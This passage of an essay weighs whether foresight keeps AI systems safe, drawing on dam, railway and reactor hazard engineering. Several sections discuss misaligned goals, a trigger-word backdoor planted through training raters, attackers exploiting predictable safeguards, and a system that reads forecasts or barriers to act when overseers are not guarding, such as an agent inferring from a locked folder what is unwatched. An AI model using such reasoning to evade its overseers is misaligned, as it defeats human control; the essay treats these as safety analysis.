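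Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider three things a system's utility function, which describes how much it values each outcome, could be, and none gives people an easy way to predict what the system will do. It could summarise what the system tends to do, as when people say that rabbits like carrots because rabbits eat them. Then nobody can know the function without already knowing the behaviour. It could be something the system learned in training, but then people have to find out what it learned. A robot trained to find the red square in a maze may have learned to prefer red floors instead, and may start painting the ground when it gets some paint. Or engineers could have written the function in directly. Knowing it would then solve the prediction problem, but they regard writing it in as a "technological fantasy" for the kinds of system that seem most likely to lead to general intelligence.

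This is a good argument that people can't know a system is aligned unless they can predict something about it, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say that every kind of prediction is sufficient. They want to predict acceptable outcomes, whereas the townspeople in the planning argument start with a forecast of danger and have to build something before they are safe.

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues write that predictability should take priority over performance. They also make the weaker claim that more predictable systems are preferable if all else is equal. The weaker claim only helps in choosing between systems that perform equally well, like the imaginary cars in their example, whereas giving predictability priority would sometimes require a buyer to choose a worse car because its failures are easier to foresee.

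The buyer might be right to do so if those failures are easy to avoid, but it would be a bad choice if nobody can avoid them. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and claim only that predictability is necessary for safety, not that it is enough.

### A danger without a remedy

If engineers discover that the dam will collapse in two hours and clearing the town takes six, people will die even though the forecast is perfect. The means premise is false in this case because there is too little time to act. Too little money can also make it false, for instance if the only adequate flood bank would cost more than the town can ever raise.

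A defender of the argument can reply that somebody should have refused to fill the reservoir. That is reasonable, but it means people need the forecast before the system starts, when they have the least experience to base it on.

*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a shorter essay in which Kuhn restates the argument, explains why this is a problem for AI. Researchers can find out what a chess program has learned by running it. They can't safely do the same with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do many kinds of intellectual work, if they suspect it may be dangerous. They could run it in a sandbox first and learn something at lower risk, but they would then be relying on the sandbox as the barrier before they knew what it had to contain.

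Developers can forecast some properties of a model they haven't built. According to Zhou and colleagues, "scaling laws" predict a language model's average error quite accurately from its size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. This helps a company decide whether a larger model is worth the money. But someone deciding whether to refuse the model needs to know which dangerous things it will do, and they can't learn that from its average error.

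People can also refuse a system because they can't forecast what it will do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take roughly this position. They put the burden of proof on those who want to deploy systems that could lead to AGI, and they think it is not enough to show that such a system is plausibly safe. This may well be wise, but it is no longer the planning argument, because it protects people through caution about a system they can't predict.

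Refusing a system can also become harder over time. A company can send back the dam's controller before installing it. Once the reservoir is full and the town relies on it for water, someone else has to work the gate in a storm if the controller is switched off. People can also come to depend on software. Zhou and colleagues give the example of people who use a language model for so long that they lose some of their ability to solve problems. If they then get a bad forecast about the system, they may be unable to do without it.

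### Someone has to act on the forecast

A single owner decides whether to run a dam, but many organisations may be able to build the same AI system, in which case one refusal does not prevent its use. Suppose ten companies could each deploy a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of declining. The chance that all ten decline is only about 35 per cent (0.9 to the power of 10).

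Real companies do not decide independently. One may hold back because the others have agreed to, or go ahead because it expects a rival to. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum most fear the second case, an arms race between companies or states. They say a ban on dangerous research would be useless unless all powerful political actors agreed to it.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think this makes refusal hopeless. In reply to the claim that nobody can control the course of technology, they point to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have greatly slowed through political will. To do the same for AI, regulators would need to tell research that might lead to AGI from harmless research, and then suppress the dangerous kind. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is any straightforward way to tell them apart. As a precedent for suppression, they mention laboratories that screen orders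 for synthetic DNA, and they suggest that companies renting out computing power could screen their customers' programs in the same way.

They don't much like any of these options. Stricter rules give people more reason to evade them, and if ordinary computers eventually become powerful enough to run a dangerous system, enforcement might require limits on those computers or widespread surveillance. They expect that a frightening but survivable accident would make governments more willing to act. That is plausible, but it means the action premise may become true only after an accident has hurt people.

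The nuclear comparison is encouraging about what governments can do, but less encouraging about AI. Those who make the comparison acknowledge that private actors can hardly develop nuclear weapons. If a dangerous AI system could one day run on a personal computer, many more people would have to refuse to run it.

### Who bears the cost

Even when people do act, the plan may burden people who gain nothing from the system. The dam's owner sells the water or the power, while the townspeople lose the use of the riverbed, listen for the siren and keep their children indoors when it sounds. This arrangement could be unfair even if the remaining risk is acceptable by any official standard.

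Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose algorithm is blind to race but rejects black applicants because it uses past addresses in poor districts, and nobody can easily find this out. Suppose instead that the bank published its rule. Applicants could then predict the decision perfectly and plan around it by going to another bank or not trying to buy a house. Publication would save them some time, but the harm would be the same, and the bank would have shifted the work of avoiding it onto its victims.

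Similarly, a developer who withholds a model's answers wherever failure seems likely also withholds some correct ones, and a stricter threshold withholds more of them. Users may accept this loss if they were the ones at risk. They have more reason to object if the developer could have repaired the model but chose the filter because it was cheaper.

Foresight can also shift the cost of harm back to a system's developer or owner. Zhou and colleagues explain that someone can be liable for damage if a different decision could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. They think the test should be whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the designers did not. Under that test, better prediction methods would leave developers with fewer excuses. But an owner can also use a published forecast as a defence, by pointing out that a swimmer ignored the siren.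 A forecast does not settle who should pay, so the planning argument needs a separate account of fairness for its conclusion to be acceptable to the people downstream.

### Predictability for attackers

If a rule for predicting when a river will rise is published, anyone can use it, including someone planning a murder. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) raise this kind of objection for language models in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*. If a model's safeguards are more predictable, attackers can predict them too and plan how to break them.

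One paper studies how far a model's answer to a restricted request will depart from the safe answer it learned in training. Using results from the theory of computation, the paper argues that if a user can only send the model prompts and doesn't know the safe answers, no efficient method can even approximate the relevant limit on the number of mistakes. It calls this situation *safety symmetry* because responsible users and attackers face the same difficulty, so responsible users can't guarantee that the safeguards will hold and attackers can't predictably break them. The paper predicts that responsible users will have the advantage, because the developer can still test and repair the model.

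The symmetry is less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. The people protecting the model have to deal with every attempt, while an attacker may need only one success and doesn't need to know in advance which attempt will work.

Secrecy can also help attackers. Spelda and Stritecky discuss an attack in which some of the people rating a model's answers during training secretly reward harmful ones whenever a request contains a trigger word. The attackers then know a trigger that auditors may be unable to find. Also, if developers keep the safe answers private to preserve the symmetry, the public has less say in what those answers should be.

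The objection shows that a forecast can be dangerous if the wrong people have it, but the planning argument doesn't require everyone to have the same forecast. A system can be predictable to some people and not to others. The townspeople need to know when the gate will open, but they don't need the password to its control system. Separating information this way is harder when what one person needs for protection would also help another person do harm. For example, a hospital that uses a language model and an attacker would both want to know which requests make the model's safeguards fail.

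### Snapshot or whole course

The word "foresight" raises a deeper problem. It can mean snapshot predictability, which covers the system as people studied it, or whole-course predictability, which also covers all its later changes, and the planning argument has difficulties under either meaning.

People can often get snapshot predictability by reading the dam's rule, testing a model on thousands of tasks or simulating its deployment. This may be enough for foresight on the day they switch the system on, but it doesn't prove constancy. If a test in May finds no water release above 600 cubic metres a second, that is not yet a reason to expect the same from a controller that has retuned itself for forty years.

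In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Arvan claims that however well a language model behaves in safety tests or early use, there are always infinitely many harmful interpretations of its goals that it might learn later. But the number of possibilities doesn't by itself show how likely harm is. Infinitely many future courses also fit the records of a bridge that has stood for a century, yet people have good reasons to think most of them unlikely, because they know how bridges work and how slowly steel changes. For a system that keeps learning, people would need comparable knowledge of how it learns, which a test of its present behaviour doesn't provide.

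With whole-course predictability, constancy is no longer a separate worry. A correct forecast already includes each retuning, each change in the river and the fence, and each new controller, so people can design their barriers for all of them. But this requires far more foresight. Zhou and colleagues observe that long-range trends tend to show up at larger scales, such as the total energy that AI consumes, but somebody building a river bank needs to know a specific detail like how high to make it.

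Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a more general reason to doubt that such forecasts are possible for very intelligent systems. It concerns deliberation, which means weighing reasons before deciding.

1. No intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
2. If a fairly simple procedure could predict whether a very intelligent system would decide to do harm, the system could run that procedure on itself and know the result in advance.
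3. So no such procedure exists.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend the first step as intuitively plausible but admit that they can't prove it from first principles. They also concede that the argument rules out only certainty, since people can be fairly sure they won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking about it at length. A planner doesn't need certainty, because a risk can be acceptable without being zero. But they reply that when human survival is at stake, an estimate should come with a provable margin of error, and they know of no reliable way to produce one for such a system. This is the stronger part of their case, because an estimated risk of one in a million is of little use if the true figure could just as easily be one in ten.

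The easiest mistake is to confuse the two meanings of "predictable". The owner tests the controller, truthfully calls it predictable, and sells houses to people who assume this means its behavior can be predicted for the next forty years.

The town might manage with something in between, testing the controller every year and keeping the right to switch it off. It would then need to know only that nothing disastrous can happen between two tests, and that it will still be able to switch the controller off at the next one. This is a modest requirement if the controller follows a fixed rule and the river changes slowly. It is harder to meet if the controller retunes itself after every storm, because it could pass its test in May and be following a different rule by June.

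## How engineers make known hazards acceptable

The routine engineers use to make known hazards acceptable closely follows the planning argument. They list what could go wrong, estimate how often it will, decide how severe an event the installation must withstand, choose barriers, and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. Each step relies on assumptions about the hazard that are usually sound for trains and water but may not be for a system that can change.

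At a level crossing, equipment called an *interlocking* keeps the train's signal at red until the road barriers are down and a person or a radar has found nothing on the rails. A train at 160 kilometres an hour covers about 44 metres a second. If it brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared, it needs about 1,400 metres to stop (44.4 squared, divided by 1.4). By the time the driver can see a car on the rails, the train is usually too close to stop, so the signals have to warn the driver much earlier.

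### Finding the hazards

Engineers often begin by reviewing a drawing of the design as a group, as in a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP). A team of five or six specialists considers how the design's behaviour could depart from what the designers intended, then works out the causes and consequences of each departure. For the gate of the imaginary dam, they might consider no flow, too much flow, and flow at the wrong time. Considering flow at the wrong time should lead them to identify the possibility of an unannounced release like the one at Cleveland Dam.

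*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts with the parts instead. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes how analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects upwards to the whole system. They score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiply the three scores to help decide what to fix first.

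According to Sulaman and colleagues, FMEA has the general limitation of considering only single causes. For example, the town's siren normally runs on mains power and has a battery as backup. A flat battery or a power cut may look harmless when considered alone, because the siren goes silent only if both happen together.

Both methods also assume that the design stays as the team analysed it. This is reasonable for a concrete spillway, which will change little in thirty years. A team that studied a self-tuning controller would have to notice whenever the controller changed its rule in a way that mattered, and then repeat the analysis.

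### Estimating how often they will happen

A *fault tree* shows which events, alone or together, could cause an accident. Engineers write the accident at the top and work backwards through its possible causes, and the causes of those, until they reach events whose frequency somebody has measured. If any one of several unlikely causes is enough, their probabilities roughly add, but if several must occur together and are independent, their probabilities multiply.

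Suppose the siren stays silent if the water gauge has failed (1 time in 1,000), or if the mains is off (1 in 100) and the battery is flat (1 in 20). On an average day, the chance of silence is then 0.001 + (0.01 × 0.05), or 0.0015. But the town needs the siren during storms, which bring down power lines. If the mains is off in one storm out of five, the chance of silence during a storm is 0.001 + (0.2 × 0.05), or 0.011, about seven times higher.

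NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes an early risk calculation that gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. The result discouraged NASA from calculating risks, and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

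Engineers take the frequencies at the bottom of a fault tree from past data, so they have to assume that those frequencies are stable. This is reasonable for batteries, because manufacturers have made millions of similar ones and know how they age. A new kind of controller has no such population behind it, and even a long record would be a poor guide to its future behavior if it kept learning.

### The worst event the structure must withstand

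Engineers decide how high to make a dam by choosing a *design basis*, the most severe event that the structure must withstand, because a frequency alone doesn't determine the height. The dam example has so far left out floods large enough to flow over the dam. These floods determine the size of its emergency spillway.

For a dam above a town, engineers often choose a flood so large that the chance of an equal or greater one in any year is 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one such flood in a century is then about 1 per cent. Suppose this flood would bring 1,600 cubic metres a second. The flow over a wide, level lip is roughly

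> Q = 2 × L × H^1.5

where Q is the flow in cubic metres a second, L is the length of the lip in metres and H is the height of the water above it. A spillway 100 metres long can pass the flood with 4 metres of water over the lip (2 × 100 × 8). If the builders put the top of the dam 5 metres above the lip, the spillway can pass about 2,240 before water runs over the dam, which is a margin of 40 per cent.

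The channel through the town carries only 800, so the design flood would still fill the streets. The spillway keeps the dam from failing and adding the contents of the reservoir to that flood. Warnings and evacuation have to protect people from the flooding that still occurs.

The margin matters because a small change in conditions can greatly increase the damage. An earth dam may be unharmed when the water is 10 centimetres below its top and wash away when the water is 10 centimetres above it. Engineers call this a *cliff-edge effect*, and international standards for nuclear plants require margins large enough to avoid it.

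No river has 10,000 years of measurements. Engineers usually have decades of records and extend a curve from them, using the same branch of statistics that Jones and colleagues applied to the rare harms of language models. The curve is valid only if large floods remain as frequent as they were, and building upstream or a warmer climate can change how often they occur.

Nuclear reactor designers plan for a set of *design-basis accidents* and must show that, in each one, fuel damage and radioactive releases would stay within authorised limits. The classic example is a break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts. The break leaves too little water to carry this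 heat away, so the plant needs separate pumps and tanks to cool the core. Designers also consider some worse accidents, called *design extension conditions*, for which they may use realistic calculations instead of deliberately pessimistic ones.

Planning of this kind can fail because the design basis is too low. Tsunamis were a known hazard at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and its owner had last assessed it for waves of about 6 metres. In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the plant and disabled nearly all the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

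### Choosing the barriers

Some kinds of barrier are better than others. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health lists them from most to least effective in NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*:

1. elimination of the hazard
2. substitution of something less hazardous
3. engineering controls, such as guards and interlocks
4. administrative controls, such as rules, training and signs
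5. personal protective equipment

Replacing a level crossing with a bridge eliminates the hazard for road users, while interlocked barriers are an engineering control and a stop sign is an administrative one. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* (2016) explains that elimination, substitution and engineering controls are more effective because they work without much human interaction. A driver who is tired, drunk or late may ignore a sign but can't collide with a train on a bridge overhead.

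Good engineering controls also fail in a safe direction. On many railways, a weak electric current runs through the rails and holds up an electromagnetic switch called a relay. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles short-circuit the rails, the relay loses current and drops, and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a dead battery also cuts the current to the relay, so most faults delay trains rather than cause accidents.

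A reactor has no state that is safe without cooling, so its designers use many barriers in sequence, an approach called *defence in depth*. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) distinguishes five levels. In an earlier IAEA description, the first level prevents abnormal operation and failures, the second detects and controls those that still occur, the third controls accidents the plant is designed to handle, and the fourth limits the consequences of severe accidents. The fifth protects people outside the plant, for example by evacuating them.

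### How reliable a barrier has to be

Engineers next decide how often each barrier may fail. The main standard for electronic and programmable barriers is IEC 61508, which covers *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* explains that functional safety involves two types of requirement. The first specifies what a protective system must do, such as keeping the signal red while the road barriers are up, and the second specifies how likely the system must be to do it.

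The standard groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SIL). PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, gives the ranges:

| Level | Chance of failure each time the barrier is needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for a barrier in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
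| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For a simple barrier that is rarely needed, the average chance of failure is about λT/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous faults that nobody notices and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by 2 because such a fault begins, on average, halfway between two tests. If a siren develops a hidden fault once in a hundred years and the town tests it every year, the chance that it fails when needed is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.005, which is within SIL 2. If the town tests it only every four years, the chance rises to 0.02, which is within SIL 1.

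This formula assumes that faults appear at random and at a steady rate, as they do in most electrical parts, but software errors are present from the start and cause failures whenever the right conditions occur. Testing can't establish the highest levels of reliability either. To support a claim of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, engineers would have to run the system for at least about that long, more than 11,000 years. Ladkin (2018), in *Component Reliability and System Safety*, calls such limits on testing a basic statistical observation that should be part of any course on system safety. Engineers who need this level of reliability therefore rely partly on how carefully the system was designed and checked.

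### Two barriers on one cable

If no single barrier is reliable enough, engineers can use several. *Layer of protection analysis*, described in an annex to IEC 61508, estimates their combined effect by multiplying their probabilities of failure.

Suppose a car gets stuck on the level crossing shortly before a train is due 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. A radar should detect the car and keep the signal red, but it fails once in 100 such events. There is also a telephone by the road, from which the driver can call the signaller, and this fails once in 10. If the failures are independent, the expected number of collisions a year is

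> 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that the radar and the telephone share a cable, and that in 1 per cent of these events the cable is broken and neither works. This is a *common-cause failure*. In the other 99 per cent, the barriers fail independently as before, so the expected number is

> 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0011

or one collision in about 900 years. The cable has made collisions eleven times more frequent, although each device on its own is as good as before.

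A better radar that failed only once in 1,000 events would reduce the figure by just 8 per cent, to 0.00101, whereas halving the number of cable faults would reduce it to 0.0006. For this reason, engineers give important barriers separate cables, separate power supplies and, if possible, different designs. The Fukushima plant had more than enough generators, but many stood where the same water could reach them.

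Duplication has its own risks. On an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem in the flight tests came from the part that managed the duplication, which was more complex than the control software itself.

### Judging what remains

No set of barriers reduces the risk to zero, so someone has to decide when to stop adding them. British law generally requires owners to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this rule in most workplaces, says the courts have given little guidance on it. The key case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, concerned a mine road whose roof and sides were not secure. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and that the greater the risk, the less weight the owner may give to the cost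 of those measures.

Regulators combine this rule with limits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the middle are tolerable only if they are ALARP, and those in the bottom are broadly acceptable. People in Britain usually quote limits of a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of death for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, with 1 in a million as the top of the broadly acceptable region. HSE does not apply exactly the same limits everywhere, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

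A second cable at the level crossing would reduce the expected collisions from 0.0011 to 0.0001 a year. If each collision kills two people, the cable would save 0.002 lives a year, or 0.08 over forty years. If the railway is prepared to spend £2 million to save a life, that benefit is worth £160,000. The railway should certainly buy the cable for £50,000, and probably for £200,000 too, because British practice allows an owner to refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. It could refuse if the cable cost £20 million.

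A risk estimate below the limit can create false confidence. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues strongly criticise current practice in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. An easy mistake is to compare each hazard separately with a limit that applies to a person's total risk. Someone exposed to twenty hazards, each just below the limit, could face a total risk of nearly twenty times the limit.

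The calculation for the cable also assumes that the same number of people will be at risk for forty years. New houses beside the line could double the traffic, and flood protection may itself encourage people to build on a flood plain.

### The safety case

The owner of a hazardous installation may have to collect all of this in a *safety case*, a written argument, with supporting evidence, that the installation is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It is in effect the planning argument for one installation, and AI companies have begun to adopt the format. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains that HSE inspectors judge whether risks are ALARP when they assess safety cases, and that people increasingly rely on regulators for reassurance about the owners' arrangements.

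A safety case for the level crossing might claim that a train will almost never reach the crossing while a car is on it. The evidence would include braking tests, failure records for the radar and a check that the cables are separate. The safety case should also state its assumptions, such as a top speed of 160 kilometres an hour. If the railway later runs trains at 200, they will need about 2,200 metres to stop, and a warning at 1,400 metres will come much too late, even though every component still works as the safety case describes. Engineers therefore also need procedures for controlling changes.

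The format has a weakness that is harder to fix. The MIT engineer Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that once a design is finished, changing it is so expensive that the people assessing it are under strong pressure not to find anything serious. Her example is a British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry found that those responsible for the aircraft's safety assessment had concentrated on showing that it was safe instead of looking for features that might make it unsafe.

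### Accidents in which nothing breaks

More fundamentally, Leveson thinks HAZOP and fault trees miss accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. Both methods date from a time when most accidents began with a broken part or a departure from normal operation. Software makes the accidents they miss more common, because it does not wear out and usually contributes to an accident by doing what its developers wanted in a situation where this is dangerous.

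She illustrates this with a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, where every protective device worked as designed until the vessels burst. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and were warming it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, but it did, and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, so an automatic system shut the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded, throwing burning pellets at two people nearby.

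Multiplying failure probabilities would not have revealed this danger, because the system that shut the outlet did not fail. Making it more reliable would have made it more certain to trap the gas. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) summarises the sociologist Charles Perrow's general explanation of why some plants are prone to such accidents. Their parts can interact in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and are so closely linked that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene.

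At Moerdijk, a sound analysis also went out of date. Scientists had tested the catalyst and found that it did not react with ethylbenzene. Its composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the test, even after similar incidents at other Shell plants. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) complains that traditional methods look for failures in a static design. In her view, accidents often follow a series of small adaptations that make a plant less safe without anyone deciding to take a greater risk.

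Her alternative treats safety as a problem of control. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), analysts draw a diagram of the people and machines that control a process, the commands they give and the information they get back. They look for ways each command could be dangerous, and Sulaman and colleagues list four. A person or machine may fail to give a needed command, give an unsafe one, give it at the wrong time, or let it stop too early or continue too long. For the dam, the analysts would notice that an ordinary release is dangerous if the gate opens before the siren sounds.

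The best comparison of HAZOP and STPA, according to Leveson, involved a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team used HAZOP and recommended 436 actions, but missed a flaw in the automation that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Researchers then gave the original design information to a second team, who used STPA and knew nothing about the fire. The second team found the flaw with less than half as many people and less than half the time.

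This is impressive, but the evidence comes from one plant, and the test used a fire that the HAZOP had already missed. Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a system that brakes a car before a collision and found similar results.

Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld who developed a rival method, accepts part of the criticism. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), he says that FMEA and fault trees, as the aircraft industry uses them, miss dangers that engineers need to find. In 2008, for example, an Airbus A330 pitched violently off Western Australia, injuring people on board, because its flight computers had accepted misleading data from a faulty unit. The usual methods had not identified this possibility.

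But Ladkin thinks engineers can do much better by improving the old methods than by learning what he calls "an entire sociological-system model". Above all, the old methods lack a way to check whether an analysis is complete, and he says STPA lacks one too. When a researcher reanalysed one of Leveson's own examples with a different technique, he found things STPA had missed, and a member of Ladkin's group then found more that both analyses had missed.

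Ladkin also defends reliable components. He points out that engineers built civil aviation, now one of the safest complex technologies, by rigorously pursuing reliable components, and they still work this way. He is also wary of Leveson's account of organisations. An early analysis of a German railway accident with her method counted missing feedback from lower to higher levels of the railway as a cause. The railway could have answered that it had operated without this feedback for 150 years with few such accidents.

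Grattan (2022), an engineer who leads conventional hazard studies, recommends STPA as a separate study alongside them, especially for human factors and unusual conditions such as maintenance.

Aviation's record is strong evidence that reliable parts prevent many accidents, but Moerdijk shows that they are not enough. More important for the planning argument, Leveson and Ladkin agree that the standard methods miss some dangers. If this is true even of aircraft and chemical plants, whose designers have drawings, foresight in the strict sense will be harder still for a trained model.

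### Hazards that respond to the barrier

The railway's calculations treat the stuck car as a random accident. A train's speed does not depend on the barriers, nor a flood's timing on the siren's battery, but some drivers do react to the barriers. Where these block only half of the road, impatient drivers sometimes swerve around them, and a longer wait makes this more tempting. A designer who lowers the barriers earlier to add a safety margin may therefore lose some of it. Full barriers or a bridge avoid most of the problem.

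The arithmetic changes more drastically if someone causes the hazard deliberately and can observe the barriers and choose when to act. Suppose that the radar is out of order 1 per cent of the time and the telephone 10 per cent, independently of each other. Both are then out of order 0.1 per cent of the time, or about nine hours a year. If a car gets stuck on the rails at random once in ten years, this will happen while both are out of order about once in 10,000 years. A saboteur who can tell when both are out of order will probably get an opportunity to leave a car on the rails within a year or so.

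Leveson says that analysts can use STPA for deliberate attacks as well as accidents, because it identifies the ways a loss could occur whatever the motive. This helps people find the nine hours. But the small number of hours no longer makes the risk acceptable when there is a saboteur. People would have to make sure that at least one of the devices always works, or that the saboteur cannot tell when none of them does.

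## When the system reacts to the forecast

A saboteur at the level crossing is dangerous because they can see when the protection has failed. Similarly, a system might learn what people have forecast about it and behave differently. More careful measurement does not solve this problem, because publishing the forecast changes the behaviour it describes.

### A device that does the opposite

Suppose the dam's controller reads the owner's forecast on a website every morning. The controller keeps the gate shut if the owner forecasts a large release that day and opens it if the owner forecasts no large release, so either forecast will be wrong.

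Write P for the published forecast and A for what the controller does, where each is either "release" or "no release". The controller follows the rule A = not-P, and the forecast is correct only if P = A. A correct forecast would therefore have to satisfy

> P = not-P

and neither answer does.

Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*. Michael Scriven presented it in 1965 as a fact about human behaviour, but a simple machine can produce it too. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction that it will flash green, and green when the prediction is red. The box needs neither free will nor randomness, and a beginner could program one.

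The puzzle is that the box would also work in a *deterministic* world, where the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. The French mathematician Laplace wrote in 1814 that a vast enough intellect, knowing every force and every position, could calculate the whole future of such a world. Yet even that intellect would fail to predict a box with two lights if it had to tell the box its prediction first.

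An observer outside the world, whose forecasts affect nothing in it, could calculate which forecast the owner will publish and then that the controller will do the opposite. But the owner's forecast is one of the causes of what the controller does. Determinism ensures that only one thing can happen, but not that anybody inside the world can announce it correctly beforehand.

A faster computer doesn't help the owner. If the owner works out that the published forecast will be wrong and changes it, the controller changes its action too. Ismael compares this to asking an oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "no". The oracle can't answer that question correctly, even if it knows everything else.

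She also argues that nobody inside the world could have the knowledge Laplace imagined. To deduce what will happen tomorrow, someone would have to know that they had collected *all* the relevant facts, since one more object could change the outcome, and collecting more facts never proves that none are missing. This limits prediction in principle, but engineers predict gates quite well without knowing the state of the universe. The contrary controller is a more practical problem because its owner's forecast fails even when the owner knows everything relevant about the controller.

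The philosopher Victor Gijsbers instead explains the problem through computability, the study of what programs can and cannot work out. Given any prediction program, a contrary program can run it to get the prediction about itself, then do the opposite. The prediction program either gets this case wrong or never finishes, so no program can correctly predict every program. Rice's theorem extends this limit to almost every question about what programs do. If Gijsbers is right, whether the device can repeat the predictor's calculation matters more than whether the predictor is inside the world.

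### Secret forecasts and visible barriers

The owner can easily avoid the problem by keeping the real forecast private. If the owner publishes "no release" and writes "release" in a notebook, the private forecast will be right. As Ismael explains, a hidden forecast no longer interferes with the event it predicts.

The contrary controller is fairly easy to manage because it reliably does the opposite of every announcement. On a day when children are playing in the riverbed, the owner can publish "release" and the gate will stay shut. Whoever makes the announcements therefore controls the system. The owner can't publish a true forecast, but can still keep people safe.

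Keeping the forecast secret fails if the system can work it out for itself. In Scriven's version of the paradox, the device has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation and does the opposite of what it predicts. The outcome may then depend on which of them can calculate faster. An owner with a much more powerful computer than the system's could still keep the forecast secret, but this is a poor plan when the system may be better at calculating than its owner.

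Barriers can also reveal a forecast. A siren set to sound at 99 metres shows that its builders expect a release at 100. A fence along one bank shows where they expect trouble. A train or an ordinary river can't use this information, so revealing it does no harm. It is a problem when a system can detect the barrier, infer what people expect, and do something harmful that the barrier does not cover. An AI agent that finds one folder locked may learn what its owners were worried about, and perhaps that they were less worried about the folder next to it.

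Planners can avoid some of this by choosing barriers that work whatever the system does, such as banks high enough for the largest release the gate can physically make. Such barriers usually cost more than ones built only for the expected danger.

Warnings are harder to protect in this way. A siren helps people only if they hear it, but a controller that detects the same warning can wait to act until they have gone back to the riverbed. The town would have to find a way to warn people without informing the controller, or stop relying on warnings.

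### Public forecasts that come true

Few systems are this contrary. Many react only partly to a forecast, and a forecaster may be able to allow for the reaction. In separate papers in 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon, used this idea to reject the claim that social scientists can't make correct public predictions. Grunberg and Modigliani dealt with market prices and Simon with the effect of polls on elections, according to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023).

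The argument represents the reaction as a function, p = R(P), where P is the public forecast and p is the actual outcome. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Suppose that P and p both lie between 0 and 1, and that R is *continuous*, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

1. If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast.
2. If the forecast is 1, the outcome can't be higher than the forecast.
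3. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the difference between outcome and forecast therefore goes from zero or above to zero or below.
4. It does so without jumping, so it must be exactly zero somewhere. The forecast at that point is correct.

This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used.

For example, suppose the owner publishes a forecast p of the chance of a large release in the coming week. A cautious controller reads the forecast and, if the figure is high, lets some water out gently in advance. The actual chance of a large release is then 0.7 − 0.5p, which falls from 70 per cent if the owner forecasts 0 to 20 per cent if the owner forecasts 1. The forecast is correct when p = 0.7 − 0.5p, so p is 0.7 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.467.

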